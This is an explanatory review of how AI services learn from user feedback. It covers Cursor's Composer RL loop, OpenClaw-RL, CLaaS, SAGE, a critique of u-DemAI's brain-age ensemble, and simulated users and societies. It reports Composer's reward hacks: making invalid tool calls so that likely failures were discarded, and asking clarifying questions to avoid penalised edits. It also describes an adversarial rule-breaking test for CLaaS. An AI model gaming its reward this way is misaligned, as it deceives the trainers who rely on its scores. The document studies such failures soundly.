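Cursor has since applied its method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that, as of March 2026, can produce a new version about every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word pieces) from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs the updated model through stored tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

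In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Code that stays in place is better evidence of benefit than a heart, because a programmer who finds a bug will usually rewrite the code. But code that stays can still contain a security hole nobody has found.

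The loop also produced two reward hacks. One involved the tool calls Composer often has to make, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second hack was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by not making one. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead, and the rate of edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up data had the opposite effect and discouraged clarifying questions. A good model would ask when a request was unclear, but both scoring methods favored one behavior whether or not the request was clear.

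Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating, because people who are trying to get work done notice when the model doesn't help, and each hack becomes a bug report. This is plausible for hacks that annoy users or change a statistic the company watches, but relying on users gives no protection against hacks they enjoy.

### Learning during use

Several research systems from 2026 go further and train the model while people use it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. When the user sends another message, a separate judge model uses it to rate the previous answer as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The judge rates each answer several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the message contains a correction, such as a complaint that the agent should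 have checked a file first, the judge also condenses the correction into a hint.

The system then computes the probability the same model would give each word of its answer if given the hint first, and trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. A correction therefore guides every word of an answer, whereas a vote gives one number for the whole answer. Serving, judging and training run in parallel, so users never wait for an update, and the system runs a training step after every 16 samples. Cursor used similar hints for a later model, Composer 2.5, but to correct mistakes in training runs rather than to learn from users' complaints.

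Wang and colleagues tested the personal agent only on simulated users. Language models played a student who wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant who wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher who wanted warm phrases like "well done!" When all three shared one model, it took an average of 10.3 sessions to satisfy them from the first message, compared with 14.5 and 14.9 for two systems that store preferences in memory. With a separate model trained for each user, it took 15.0 sessions and the advantage disappeared.

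A program can check these style preferences, which makes them much easier to learn than a preference for sound advice. The student's wish is also strange to satisfy, because it was meant to hide the use of AI from the teacher. The feedback loop served the student well, but a school would probably not consider that progress toward its values.

In *CLaaS* (continual learning as a service), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) try to learn more from each conversation by keeping recent ones in a replay buffer and training the model on them repeatedly. The training changes only an adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the model), and the system loads each new adapter into the live server.

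In the test, Qwen3-8B had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them and adapted its attacks as the defence improved. Without training, Qwen3-8B resisted 27.2% of the time. After 100 scenarios, the best training method raised this to 75.2%, compared with 24.1% for a version that was only given past examples in its prompt. The 75.2% was measured on scenarios the model had already trained on, and it averaged 61.2% on scenarios it had not yet reached. However, the rewards came from an automatic checker that could detect exactly whether the model had broken a rule, and users' reactions are rarely as reliable.

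### Changing the text around the model

A service can also learn from feedback without retraining its model. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tests a memory system from the authors' own employer. After each conversation, an agent records a lesson as a rule for what to do in a particular situation. The rules go into a shared store that the agent can search in later conversations. Unlike personal memory, this store can change how the service treats everyone.

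The researchers gave the agent 97 banking tasks with simulated customers, four times each. Mistral Large, an open-weights model, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory. The rate rose to 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also received the correct actions after each failure. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Mistral was less consistent with corrections, though. After solving a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it had learned only whether it had succeeded. The feedback was always accurate and the tasks were repeated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when customers are mistaken or problems are new.

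*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback to rewrite the system prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. In each round, AI agents look for patterns in recent conversations and draft up to three new prompts, which go through clinical review. An A/B test of about 48 hours then measures how many users return the next day. The team discards any prompt that does worse on stored tests of safety or sycophancy and adopts the one with the largest gain in return visits, or keeps the current prompt if none does better. The researchers defend return visits as a stand-in for health partly because people who used Ash more also improved more on a standard depression questionnaire. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people who are getting better find it easier to keep up a habit.

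Written lessons eventually crowd a model's context window. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of adding lessons levelled off, so they trained the model to act as if it had read them and then started collecting new ones. Performance improved over successive rounds, but only on two simple text-based games.

| System | Time to an update | What changes | Who reacted in the test |
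|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's character chat | 3 to 6 weeks | Weights | Real users and annotators |
| Ash | About 2 days | System prompt | Real users |
| Composer | About 5 hours | Weights | Real users |
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Weights | Real users |
| OpenClaw-RL | Every 16 samples | Weights | Simulated users |
| CLaaS | During use | Adapter | An automatic checker |
| Shared memory | After each conversation | Stored rules | An automatic checker |

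The three fastest designs have not yet shown that they work with real people's feedback, which is noisier than a simulation and sometimes dishonest.

### What speed gains and what it costs

There is good evidence that fresh data helps. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and one on prompts from older versions'. In an A/B test, the copy trained on fresh prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Fallah and colleagues found that reusing conversations helped up to a point. With one training method, results improved as the researchers raised the maximum age of the data from 1 update to 25, but collapsed when they raised it to 50. By then the model had changed too much for its old conversations to be a reliable guide.

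However, a fast loop makes slow harms even harder to catch. A five-hour cycle allows about 33 releases a week, so dozens of newer versions would come out during a seven-day test of one version. If a harm came to light after three weeks, the company would struggle to tell which of about 100 versions had caused it. People also can't review every version closely at that pace, so releases depend mostly on automatic tests.

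Short tests are also noisy. In the eight rounds on Ash, only two of the winning prompts beat the old one by a statistically convincing margin. Adding up the measured gains gives a 29.4% increase in next-day return visits, but this overstates the improvement. Even if three prompts are equally good, one will do best in the test through luck, and a team that adopts it will count that luck as progress. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this and got 13.2%, less than half the uncorrected figure. The corrected gain was still clearly above zero, so many small, uncertain steps can add up to a real improvement. A provider that runs more rounds without this correction will mistake luck for progress more often.

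The speed of a loop also depends on how quickly people can judge the result. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become slower and less frequent, but clearer, as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work.

### Step size, checks, staged release and rollback

Providers can reduce these risks by limiting how much the model changes in one step. Besides the KL penalty, a common method is clipping, which compares a word's probability in the new model with its probability in the version that wrote the response. Wang and colleagues cap this ratio at 1.28, so if a word in a well-received answer had a probability of 10%, that answer stops raising it once it reaches 12.8%. They also cap how strongly a hint can influence the model. In one experiment, half of the answers grew to the length limit without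 this second cap, compared with a fifth with it. Small steps can still add up, as they can with a KL penalty measured from the latest release. Five steps at the 1.28 limit could raise the same word's probability from 10% to 34%.

Held-out checks test a candidate on data that was not used to train it. Meta keeps its evaluation conversations separate from its training conversations, and a warning sign about version 12 appeared in the internal traffic but not in the user traffic. Such checks miss some problems, and GitHub's researchers found that their offline tests did not perfectly predict how users would react. A fixed set of tests also becomes less informative when there are dozens of candidates a week, because some bad ones will pass by chance.

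In a staged release, the provider exposes users to a new version gradually. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) describes how Roblox, a gaming platform, began with a week-long shadow deployment, in which the new model processed real requests but users didn't see its output. This showed that the model was fast and reliable enough. Roblox then ran a four-day A/B test of one of the model's several functions, with 10% of traffic in each group. A shadow deployment can reveal crashes and delays but not bad effects on people, since nobody sees the answers. To catch slow harms, a provider that updates often could keep a small random group of users on an old version for several months and compare them with everyone else. This would show the combined effect of hundreds of updates, but not which update was responsible, and the group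 would miss any real improvements.

If a bad version gets through anyway, the provider can roll back to an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This requires a saved version that the provider still trusts, which may be hard to identify after a slow decline. Undoing an update is easier when the learning is stored outside the main model. An operator can remove an adapter, restore an old system prompt or delete a single bad rule from a shared memory, but nobody can easily remove one user's influence from a model's weights. Rolling back also leaves the bad version's feedback in the logs. If that version flattered people, the thumbs-up clicks it earned will be used in the next round of training unless someone removes them.

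## Evolutionary search over cloud services: the u-DemAI system

A provider can also change a service's answers without retraining any model, by combining the answers of several models and adjusting the weight of each. Zhaonian Zhang and Richard Jiang of Lancaster University did this with u-DemAI (user-centric evolutionary democratic AI), a system introduced in *User-Centric Democratization towards Social Value Aligned Medical AI Services*. They describe it as a "user-in-the-loop iteration" that steers cloud services toward social values. They report that ordinary users improved on systems built by experts, but no users took part in the experiment, so it isn't direct evidence for steering by feedback. Its good results may also owe a lot to information that the competing systems didn't have.

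### From preferences to a weighted mix

Zhang and Jiang imagine a public platform where people upload models they have trained on their own data. The platform tests each model and lists the results. Someone who wants a prediction then picks some models and says what matters most, such as accuracy, fairness across age groups or a balance of the two. Software does the technical work of meeting that goal.

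The goal takes the form of a weighted score:

F = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂

In the experiment, m₁ measures the size of the prediction errors and m₂ how strongly they depend on a person's age. The user sets α₁ and α₂, so someone who cares mainly about fairness would raise α₂.

The platform then adds up the services' predictions, each multiplied by a weight. For person j,

combined prediction = w₁c₁ⱼ + w₂c₂ⱼ + …

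where c₁ⱼ is service 1's prediction for that person and w₁ is the weight of service 1. If two services put someone's age at 30 and 40, and their weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the combined estimate is 33. Researchers call such a combination an ensemble. It often beats its best member, because different models make different mistakes and these partly cancel out.

The remaining step is to find the weights that give the best score. The paper's formula maximizes F, which must be a mistake, since both parts of F are better when they are small. *Towards Explainable AI Modelling on Brain Ageing* (Zhang, 2025), a doctoral thesis that revisits u-DemAI, changes the formula to minimize F.

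### How a particle swarm finds the weights

u-DemAI searches for the weights with particle swarm optimization, a method that resembles the flocking of birds. It is one of a family of evolutionary methods, some of which now use language-model agents. In u-DemAI, each particle is just a candidate set of weights, so with four services it is a list of four numbers. The particles start at random positions and move in steps. Two points attract each particle: the best weights it has found so far (its personal best) and the best weights that any particle has found (the group best). The update rules are

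new velocity = ω × old velocity + γ₁r₁ × (personal best − position) + γ₂r₂ × (group best − position)

new position = old position + new velocity

ω sets how far a particle keeps going in its current direction, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of the two pulls. The program draws r₁ and r₂ at random between 0 and 1 for every step. It then scores the new position, which becomes the particle's personal best if it scores better than the previous best. Zhang and Jiang set ω, γ₁ and γ₂ all to 0.2.

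An invented example with two services and three particles shows one update. Services A and B estimate the ages of two people whose true ages are 20 and 30. A's estimates are 23 and 32, and B's are 18 and 24. To keep the arithmetic simple, the particles start at rest, every random number is 0.5, and the only goal is a low average error.

| Particle | Starting weights (A, B) | Average error | Weights after one step | Average error |
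|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.25 years | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.25 years |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.10 | 1.85 years | 0.86, 0.14 | 1.59 years |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.90 | 3.35 years | 0.14, 0.86 | 3.09 years |

Particle 1 is at the group best. Particle 2 is still at its personal best, so only the group best pulls on it. Its new velocity for service A's weight is 0.2 × 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.90) = −0.04, which lowers the weight from 0.90 to 0.86. Service B's weight rises by the same amount. Particle 3 moves toward the group best from the other side, and particle 1 stays where it is because both of its pulls are zero.

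After two more steps, particle 2 reaches weights of about 0.78 and 0.22, with an average error of 1.04 years, lower than any particle had at the start. This also beats particle 1, so the group best moves there and the other two particles start moving toward it.

### The brain-age experiment

Zhang and Jiang tested u-DemAI on estimating people's ages from MRI scans of their brains. Fisch, Leenings and colleagues (2021) write in *Predicting Chronological Age From Structural Neuroimaging* that the gap between this "brain age" and a person's real age may serve as a marker of disease risk. But models tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people, because their estimates drift toward the average age in the training data. Zhang and Jiang call this ageism. They measure it by the correlation between a person's age and the error in the estimate, where 0 means the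 errors don't rise or fall steadily with age.

The data were 2,641 brain scans of healthy people aged 16 to 90, with three-quarters for training and the rest, about 660, for testing. Four models stood in for cloud services. Three were neural networks that took the scans as input (GoogLeNet, ResNet and a simpler network), and the fourth applied support vector regression, an older statistical method, to measurements of the brain's surface. The researchers ran a separate search for each of three "communities" (people aged 16–30, 31–60 and 61 or over), with 300 particles and 100 iterations. The weights stopped changing after about 45 iterations for the youngest group and about 36 for the other two.

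They compared the result with the four services and with three expert-designed ensembles, one of which was their own earlier work. The thesis later added two correlations missing from the original table.

| System | Average error | Correlation of error with age |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 3.70 years | 0.34 |
| ResNet | 3.92 years | 0.33 |
| Simpler network | 4.34 years | 0.13 |
| Support vector regression | 5.19 years | 0.55 |
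| Ensemble of seven algorithms | 3.33 years | 0.21 |
| Ensemble of simpler methods | 3.76 years | 0.27 |
| Zhang and Jiang's earlier ensemble | 3.19 years | 0.06 |
| u-DemAI | 2.99 years | 0.01 |

The paper also lists the slope of each system's errors against age, but these slopes can't be in years of error per year of age. If they were, GoogLeNet's slope of 1.13 would mean that its estimates fell as people got older.

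u-DemAI beat every individual service and every expert ensemble in the comparison on both accuracy and age bias, even though the people guiding it need no technical training and only have to say what they value. From these results, Zhang and Jiang draw the bold conclusion that non-experts can consistently improve AI systems through a "natural democratic process". Their conclusion contradicts critics of public participation, who worry that people without technical training will spoil systems that experts have carefully designed.

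The experiment also suggests why communities might want their own mixes. GoogLeNet's errors depended least on age within the young group, the simpler network's within the middle group, and ResNet's within the oldest group. A provider that picked one service for everybody would therefore serve some groups worse than it had to.

### A user-in-the-loop method without users

Published mathematical results on particle swarms contradict the paper's claim about convergence. The other objections to u-DemAI in this section are inferences from the paper's equations, assumptions and tables, not published criticisms.

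The most basic limitation is that no users took part, whether by rating predictions, choosing services or setting weights. Zhang and Jiang assume that all users have the same preferences, α₁ = α₂ = 0.5. They place the update of the personal bests "in the loop of people's feedback", but at that step the program compares error scores calculated from known ages. Each particle is a possible answer to the same question, not a simulated user. Koster and colleagues' better-known "Democratic AI" learned from the votes of real players, who could disagree. In u-DemAI, users have identical preferences by assumption, so a vote would have no disagreement to settle.

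Zhang accepts much of this in the thesis, writing that the swarm "does not aim to directly simulate human feedback". Real people may be inconsistent or change their minds, so Zhang warns that the system may look more stable in the experiment than it would be in use. But Zhang also calls the swarm a proxy for collective user behaviour and repeats the claim that including non-experts allowed u-DemAI to surpass the experts' systems.

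Even the assumed preferences are misleading, because equal weights make accuracy count for much more than fairness. The errors are in years and mostly lie between 3 and 5, while a correlation can't exceed 1. With equal weights, GoogLeNet scores 2.02 (half of 3.70 plus half of 0.34) and the simpler network scores 2.24. Lower is better, so a user with these weights would get GoogLeNet, although its correlation with age is more than twice as high. If the researchers had measured errors in decades, the simpler network would have scored better, with 0.28 against 0.36. A user who wanted to give accuracy and fairness equal importance would have to know that the units affect the result, which weakens the claim that people only need to say what they value.

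The fairness measure can also miss differences in accuracy between age groups. A system could be off by two years for young people and eight for old people, and the correlation would still be about zero if its estimates were too high as often as too low in both groups. This is a real possibility, because Zhang found that all four models made much larger errors for people over 70. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives u-DemAI's average error for each age group.

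### Age groups that reveal part of the answer

Zhang and Jiang grouped people by their true age, which the services were meant to estimate. u-DemAI then used the weights for each person's group, even in the test, so the choice of weights gave the system the person's approximate age.

For young people, this is a big hint. Someone recorded as 30 may be almost 31, so the 16–30 group spans 15 years. If ages are spread evenly, always guessing the midpoint of 23.5 gives an average error of a quarter of the span, or 3.75 years. GoogLeNet, the best single service, had an average error of 3.70 years across all ages, so guessing without the scan does almost as well for this group. The hint helps less for older people, since guessing the midpoint of a 30-year group gives an average error of about 7.5 years.

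u-DemAI doesn't guess midpoints, but its weights can still make use of the hint. Suppose the services' estimates for the young group average 25 when the true average is 23. If the weights add up to 0.92 instead of 1, the combined estimates will average 23. In the oldest group, where the services tend to guess too low, weights that add up to more than 1 can raise the estimates. Separate weights can therefore cancel much of the age bias that the correlation measures, even if the system has learned nothing new about brains.

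This design can reasonably be defended, since real users know their age and a platform could ask for it. But a fair comparison would then give the competing systems the same information. Using true age would also make brain age less useful as a health marker, because two people with identical scans could get different brain ages if one was 30 and the other was 31.

Zhang doesn't discuss this problem in the thesis, but an earlier chapter contains a remedy. In that chapter, Zhang combines the same four models but chooses each person's age group from the average of the models' estimates, which doesn't require knowing the person's real age.

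### What the convergence result proves

Zhang and Jiang say they have "rigorous proof" that the process converges toward optimal social values. The result they cite is that each particle's position approaches

(1 − a) × personal best + a × group best, where a = γ₂ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

In u-DemAI the two pulls are equally strong, so a is one half, and the particle settles midway between the two best points. This assumes that those points stay fixed, as Zhang's longer derivation makes explicit. If they stayed fixed in the example with services A and B, particle 3 would settle at weights of 0.3 and 0.7, with an average error of 2.05 years, which is worse than the 1.25 years particle 1 had at the start. In a real run, particle 3's personal best would change as it found better weights, so the proof would no longer apply.

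The formula comes from van den Bergh (2001), *An Analysis of Particle Swarm Optimizers*, whose proofs about reaching the best solution are for modified versions of the method. For the original version, van den Bergh and Engelbrecht (2010) showed in *A Convergence Proof for the Particle Swarm Optimiser* that the swarm isn't guaranteed to reach even a local optimum, meaning a point that beats everything close to it. This is nearly the opposite of the result u-DemAI needs. If all the particles come to rest at the same point, both pulls are zero and the swarm stagnates there, even if slightly different weights would be better. *Particle Swarm Optimization* (2018), a survey of the field, likewise warns that the point where particles settle may not be an optimum.

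More recent theory goes further but still does not establish the claim. *From Consensus-Based Optimization to Particle Swarm Optimization* (2026) identifies settings for which an existing theorem guarantees convergence close to the best solution. But the theorem covers an idealized, continuous-time version of the method and holds only under certain conditions.

With u-DemAI's settings, the particles would settle quickly wherever they ended up. If every random number takes its average value and the best points are fixed, a particle's distance from its settling point soon shrinks by about 28% per step, halving roughly every two steps. The weights stopped changing within 45 iterations, which is unsurprising at this rate and is little evidence of how good they were.

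The missing guarantee may not have mattered much in practice, because a swarm of 300 particles searching for only four weights had a good chance of getting close to the best mix. However, Zhang and Jiang write that u-DemAI "always predicts higher than chronological age". If this is true of every person, slightly smaller weights would have improved every estimate, and the swarm stopped too early. The remark may only describe the trend line in their graph. A live service would face a harder problem than this experiment did, because users would react to each new mix and the best weights might keep changing.

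### Comparison with ordinary ensembles

The earlier chapter of the thesis also shows how well an ordinary ensemble can perform with the same four models and the same data. Zhang used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, the best single model | 3.88 years |
| Simple average of the four models | 3.57 years |
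| One set of weights for everyone | 3.52 years |
| Separate weights for narrow age groups | 3.19 years |

Zhang found the weights by least squares, a standard method that minimizes squared errors, without a swarm or any user preferences. A simple average reduced the error by 0.31 years. With separate weights for narrow age groups, the average error ranged from 2.98 to 3.35 years across the five tests. u-DemAI's 2.99 years came from a single split of the data and falls within that range, so the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

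A rough calculation supports this. u-DemAI's errors had a standard deviation of 2.67 years, and the test included about 660 people, so the margin of error on the average is about 0.2 years. u-DemAI beat GoogLeNet by much more than that, but it beat the earlier ensemble by only 0.2 years. Zhang acknowledges that the thesis doesn't test for statistical significance and leaves this to future work.

The comparison also left out the strongest expert system. The scans came from a 2019 contest in which, as Fisch and colleagues report, 79 teams competed for the lowest average error and, separately, for the lowest error with a correlation between error and age below 0.10. The seven-algorithm ensemble that Zhang and Jiang used for comparison had finished third on accuracy. The winners, Gong, Beckmann and colleagues, combined 45 neural networks and reached an average error of 2.90 years, as they describe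 in *Optimising a Simple Fully Convolutional Network for Accurate Brain Age Prediction* (2021).

Gong and colleagues also corrected the age bias in a simple way. They fitted a straight line to the errors by age for people whose ages they knew, then used it to adjust the estimates for everyone else. The correlation shrank from −0.39 to −0.03, while the average error rose only to 2.95 years. The contest organizers kept the true ages in the test set hidden, so the team couldn't have used them to sort people into groups. The team used a different test set and a different type of correlation from u-DemAI, so a difference of a few hundredths of a year means nothing. But a team of experts had matched u-DemAI on both accuracy and age bias two years before it was published.

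### What a fair test would need

A fair test would have real patients and doctors set the balance between accuracy and fairness. The choice could be put to them in plain terms, such as how many extra months of average error they would accept for a given reduction in age bias. The researchers could then compare the results with those from a fixed default and from settings chosen by experts. If people couldn't tell the results apart, or preferred the default, user participation would have added little.

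The groups would have to be based on information available to the system without the answer. Sex or hospital would work, as would the estimated age that Zhang used in the earlier ensemble. If the researchers wanted to use true age, they would have to give it to every system in the comparison.

Ordinary ensembles should also use the same models, training data and goal. A simple average and a least-squares fit would show how much of the gain comes from combining models. Having the swarm and a standard method optimize the same score would show whether the swarm adds anything. The researchers would need to repeat the test on several splits of the data, and preferably on scans whose ages they couldn't see.

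A brain-age service is also hard to steer by users' reactions. People know their real age but not the condition of their brain, so they can't tell whether a large gap between their real and estimated ages is a mistake or a warning. Many would presumably be happier with a younger estimate. A test that counted thumbs-up clicks could reward flattering estimates, and researchers would have to follow the participants' health for years to find out which mix served them best.

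## Simulated users and simulated communities

Many developers build simulated users, which are programs that produce the requests or reactions a person might give. The particles in u-DemAI, by contrast, did not represent people. Most simulated users are now language models playing the role of a user. They can imitate people quite well in a narrow setting if they have learned from people's behavior in that setting. In open conversation, they still don't accurately reproduce when people object or give up, or how widely people differ.

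### What developers simulate

Testing on the public is slow and exposes people to bad versions. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) points out that an A/B test needs enough users, engineering work and usually weeks of data, so a team that could predict the result could drop weak candidates early. A simulated class could try out hundreds of versions of the homework helper overnight, so no real student would have to use the worst ones.

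A single prompt can be enough to create a simulated user. For *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), researchers gave a small Llama model a description of a survey participant, with details such as age, religion, politics and income, and the person's earlier answers where they had them. They told the model to respond as that person would, without hedging.

A simulated student can generate a request, such as a question about fractions, or a reaction, such as a complaint that the answer made no sense. A simulated community is more ambitious, because its members judge one another, and researchers hope to watch norms form and train a model on those norms. Requests are probably the easiest to simulate, since they only need to be plausible and varied. Reactions have to match what real people would do, because they determine how the model changes.

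### Virtual players and a real vote

The best evidence that simulated people can guide a design comes from a game about sharing money. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) looked for a sharing rule that players would vote for. In each round, one of four players receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. All four choose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before the rule divides it among them. If everyone gets an equal share, a coin in the fund returns only 0.4 coins to the person who contributed it (1.6 / 4), so each player earns the most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

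The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, worked in five steps.

1. They recorded people playing the game, which gave them about 4,000 records.
2. They trained neural networks on the records to contribute and vote as people did.
3. They used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players.
4. They had new groups of real people play ten rounds under that rule and ten under a rival, then vote on which to use for a final set of paid rounds.
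5. They added the new data to the virtual players' training and repeated the process.

The resulting rule won 66.2% of real votes against equal shares, and 60.8% against a rule that paid each player 1.6 times their own contribution. It won 54.5% against its closest rival, which paid players according to the fraction of their coins they had contributed. The simulation with virtual players had correctly predicted that this rival would be the strongest. However, the new rule had no reliable lead over this rival when the starting coins were most unequal.

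Koster and colleagues also tested whether the human data mattered. They designed a second rule using virtual players that maximized their own earnings, and 57.2% of real players preferred the rule based on imitations of people. The second rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richest player then stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When all four players started with the same number of coins, people liked the two rules about equally.

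This is strong evidence because real people, playing for money, made the final judgment. But the virtual players only had to choose a number of coins and vote, whereas someone using a chatbot can write anything or leave.

### Training in a simulated society

In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced people altogether with three simulated societies of 100 agents each, using a different OpenAI model for each society. An agent answered one of 9,662 controversial questions, nearby agents rated the answer and explained their ratings, and the agent then revised it. ChatGPT scored the answers as an outside observer, and the simulation ran until those scores stopped improving.

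Alpaca, a small open model, was trained on the resulting 169,000 examples in three stages. It learned first to imitate highly rated answers, then to write critiques, and finally to criticize a bad answer and replace it with a better one. People rated the results from 1 to 10. On ordinary questions, the average score rose from 5.49 to 7.35. On an adversarial test, with a bad answer attached to each question, it rose from 2.52 to 8.23. A conventional reward-model method using the same data scored 5.69 on the ordinary questions and 5.22 on the adversarial test.

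The adversarial result is less impressive than it looks because the last stage of training closely resembles the test. In both, the model is given a bad answer and has to produce a good one. Without that stage, the score was 6.59, still a large improvement.

A bigger concern is that the method may have passed existing judgments on to a smaller model, leaving little for the simulated community to work out. Liu and colleagues gave the agents a rule to follow, and the models behind the agents had already learned OpenAI's idea of a good answer. The researchers warn that such simulations might mostly reflect mainstream values, and that their society treats norms as fixed. The models they used are now obsolete, but a society of newer models would also start from the values of the company that trained them.

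### Breeding agents to fit changing norms

*Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) simulates a society from 2000 to 2050 in which each decade brings a new norm, such as putting environmental sustainability first. Each agent has a personality, a career and a set of beliefs. Every two years, an observer model scores each agent's fitness based on its actions and its answers to a questionnaire about the current norm.

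The agents with the highest scores survive and reproduce. A new agent inherits each trait from one of two parents at random, a language model sometimes rewrites a trait as a mutation, and the new agents replace those with the lowest scores. The weights of the underlying model never change. When a new decade began, two existing methods in which an agent learns from feedback performed worse, because the agents were still acting on lessons from the old norm. The evolving population stayed fairly stable. Li and colleagues think this is because a varied population probably already contains some agents that suit the next norm.

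The experiment provides little evidence about how real norms form. In the main tests, the researchers wrote every norm and questionnaire in advance, and GPT-3.5 was both the default observer and, in some runs, the model behind the agents. This kind of selection would also fit agents to an oppressive norm as readily as to a fair one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that norms in their system could evolve in unethical directions, and recommend that regulators watch for this.

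Later work has moved from evolving the agents to evolving their rules. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* describes a society of six AI agents that must gather resources, complete team projects and avoid elimination. A program proposes changes to the rulebook, tries them in the simulation and keeps those that work. This may coordinate AI agents well, but people wouldn't necessarily endorse the rules that help those agents survive.

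### Agents built from interviews

A simulation could instead start from what real people say about themselves. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games, which showed how consistent each person's answers and choices were over time.

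The researchers gave a language model each person's details and asked it to answer as that person. They have since rerun the work with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often its answers matched the person's own on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Basis for the answer | Match with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
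| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulating people from only their age, race, politics and similar traits is barely more accurate than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Many simulated users are built from nothing else. Adding interviews helps a lot, and most of the benefit doesn't require a full two-hour interview. Accuracy was still 67.1% after a random 80% of each transcript was removed.

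The interviews didn't help predict behaviour. In the games, every version of the simulation predicted people's choices about as accurately as guessing the average choice for everyone. This is a bad sign for feedback loops, because what users do with an answer is more like a choice in a game than an opinion in a survey.

The five experiments are the part of the study most like an A/B test. Simulations that used demographic details exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those that used interviews and surveys by 4.9. Both were much better at ranking the experiments by effect size, with a correlation of 0.92 for the simulations that used interviews and surveys. A provider might therefore learn which of several changes will have the largest effect, but not whether that effect will be large. Five experiments are too few to be confident even about the ranking.

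Interviews are also expensive. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses existing public interviews to avoid this cost, but this limits the simulated community to people who have given public interviews.

### Simulated customers and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared how simulated users and people converse with the same AI agent. They used τ-bench, a test in which the agent handles flight bookings and shop orders for a simulated customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in its 165 tasks, and tested 31 simulators on the same tasks.

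The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. About 29% of real customers' messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Real customers also left out details and got angry, while GPT-4o was polite about three times as often as they were. Simulated customers tended to supply their name, email address and order number at once, so the agent had less to find out. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". When they asked GPT-5.1 to rate the conversations, it gave the agent higher scores than people did for being human-like and for willingness to use it again.

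These people were also playing a part, and someone paid to return an imaginary jacket won't decide that it isn't worth the trouble. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examines customers who were free to leave, using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the start of a real conversation, had it write the customer's next message, and used another model to classify that message and the real one.

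The simulator almost exactly matched people who went on to buy, but it made the others seem much more interested than they were. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages and weighed up the offer in 21.9%, while simulated non-buyers showed resistance in 13.5% and weighed up the offer in 40.1%. Chen also told the simulator it could act bored or impatient. This lowered simulated interest on average, but for the wrong people, and the difference between its errors on buyers and on non-buyers barely changed. A sales agent trained on these reactions could learn that pressure works, because simulated customers keep asking about the price when real ones would have left.

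Newer models have different faults. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly agreed or disagreed with something the user believed, and compared the user's real reply with a simulator's. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. The main simulator, a GPT-6 model called Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each. A language model's judgments of whether the assistant had been right help explain the difference.

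| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed, and was right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Disagreed, and was wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Agreed, and was right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Agreed, and was wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

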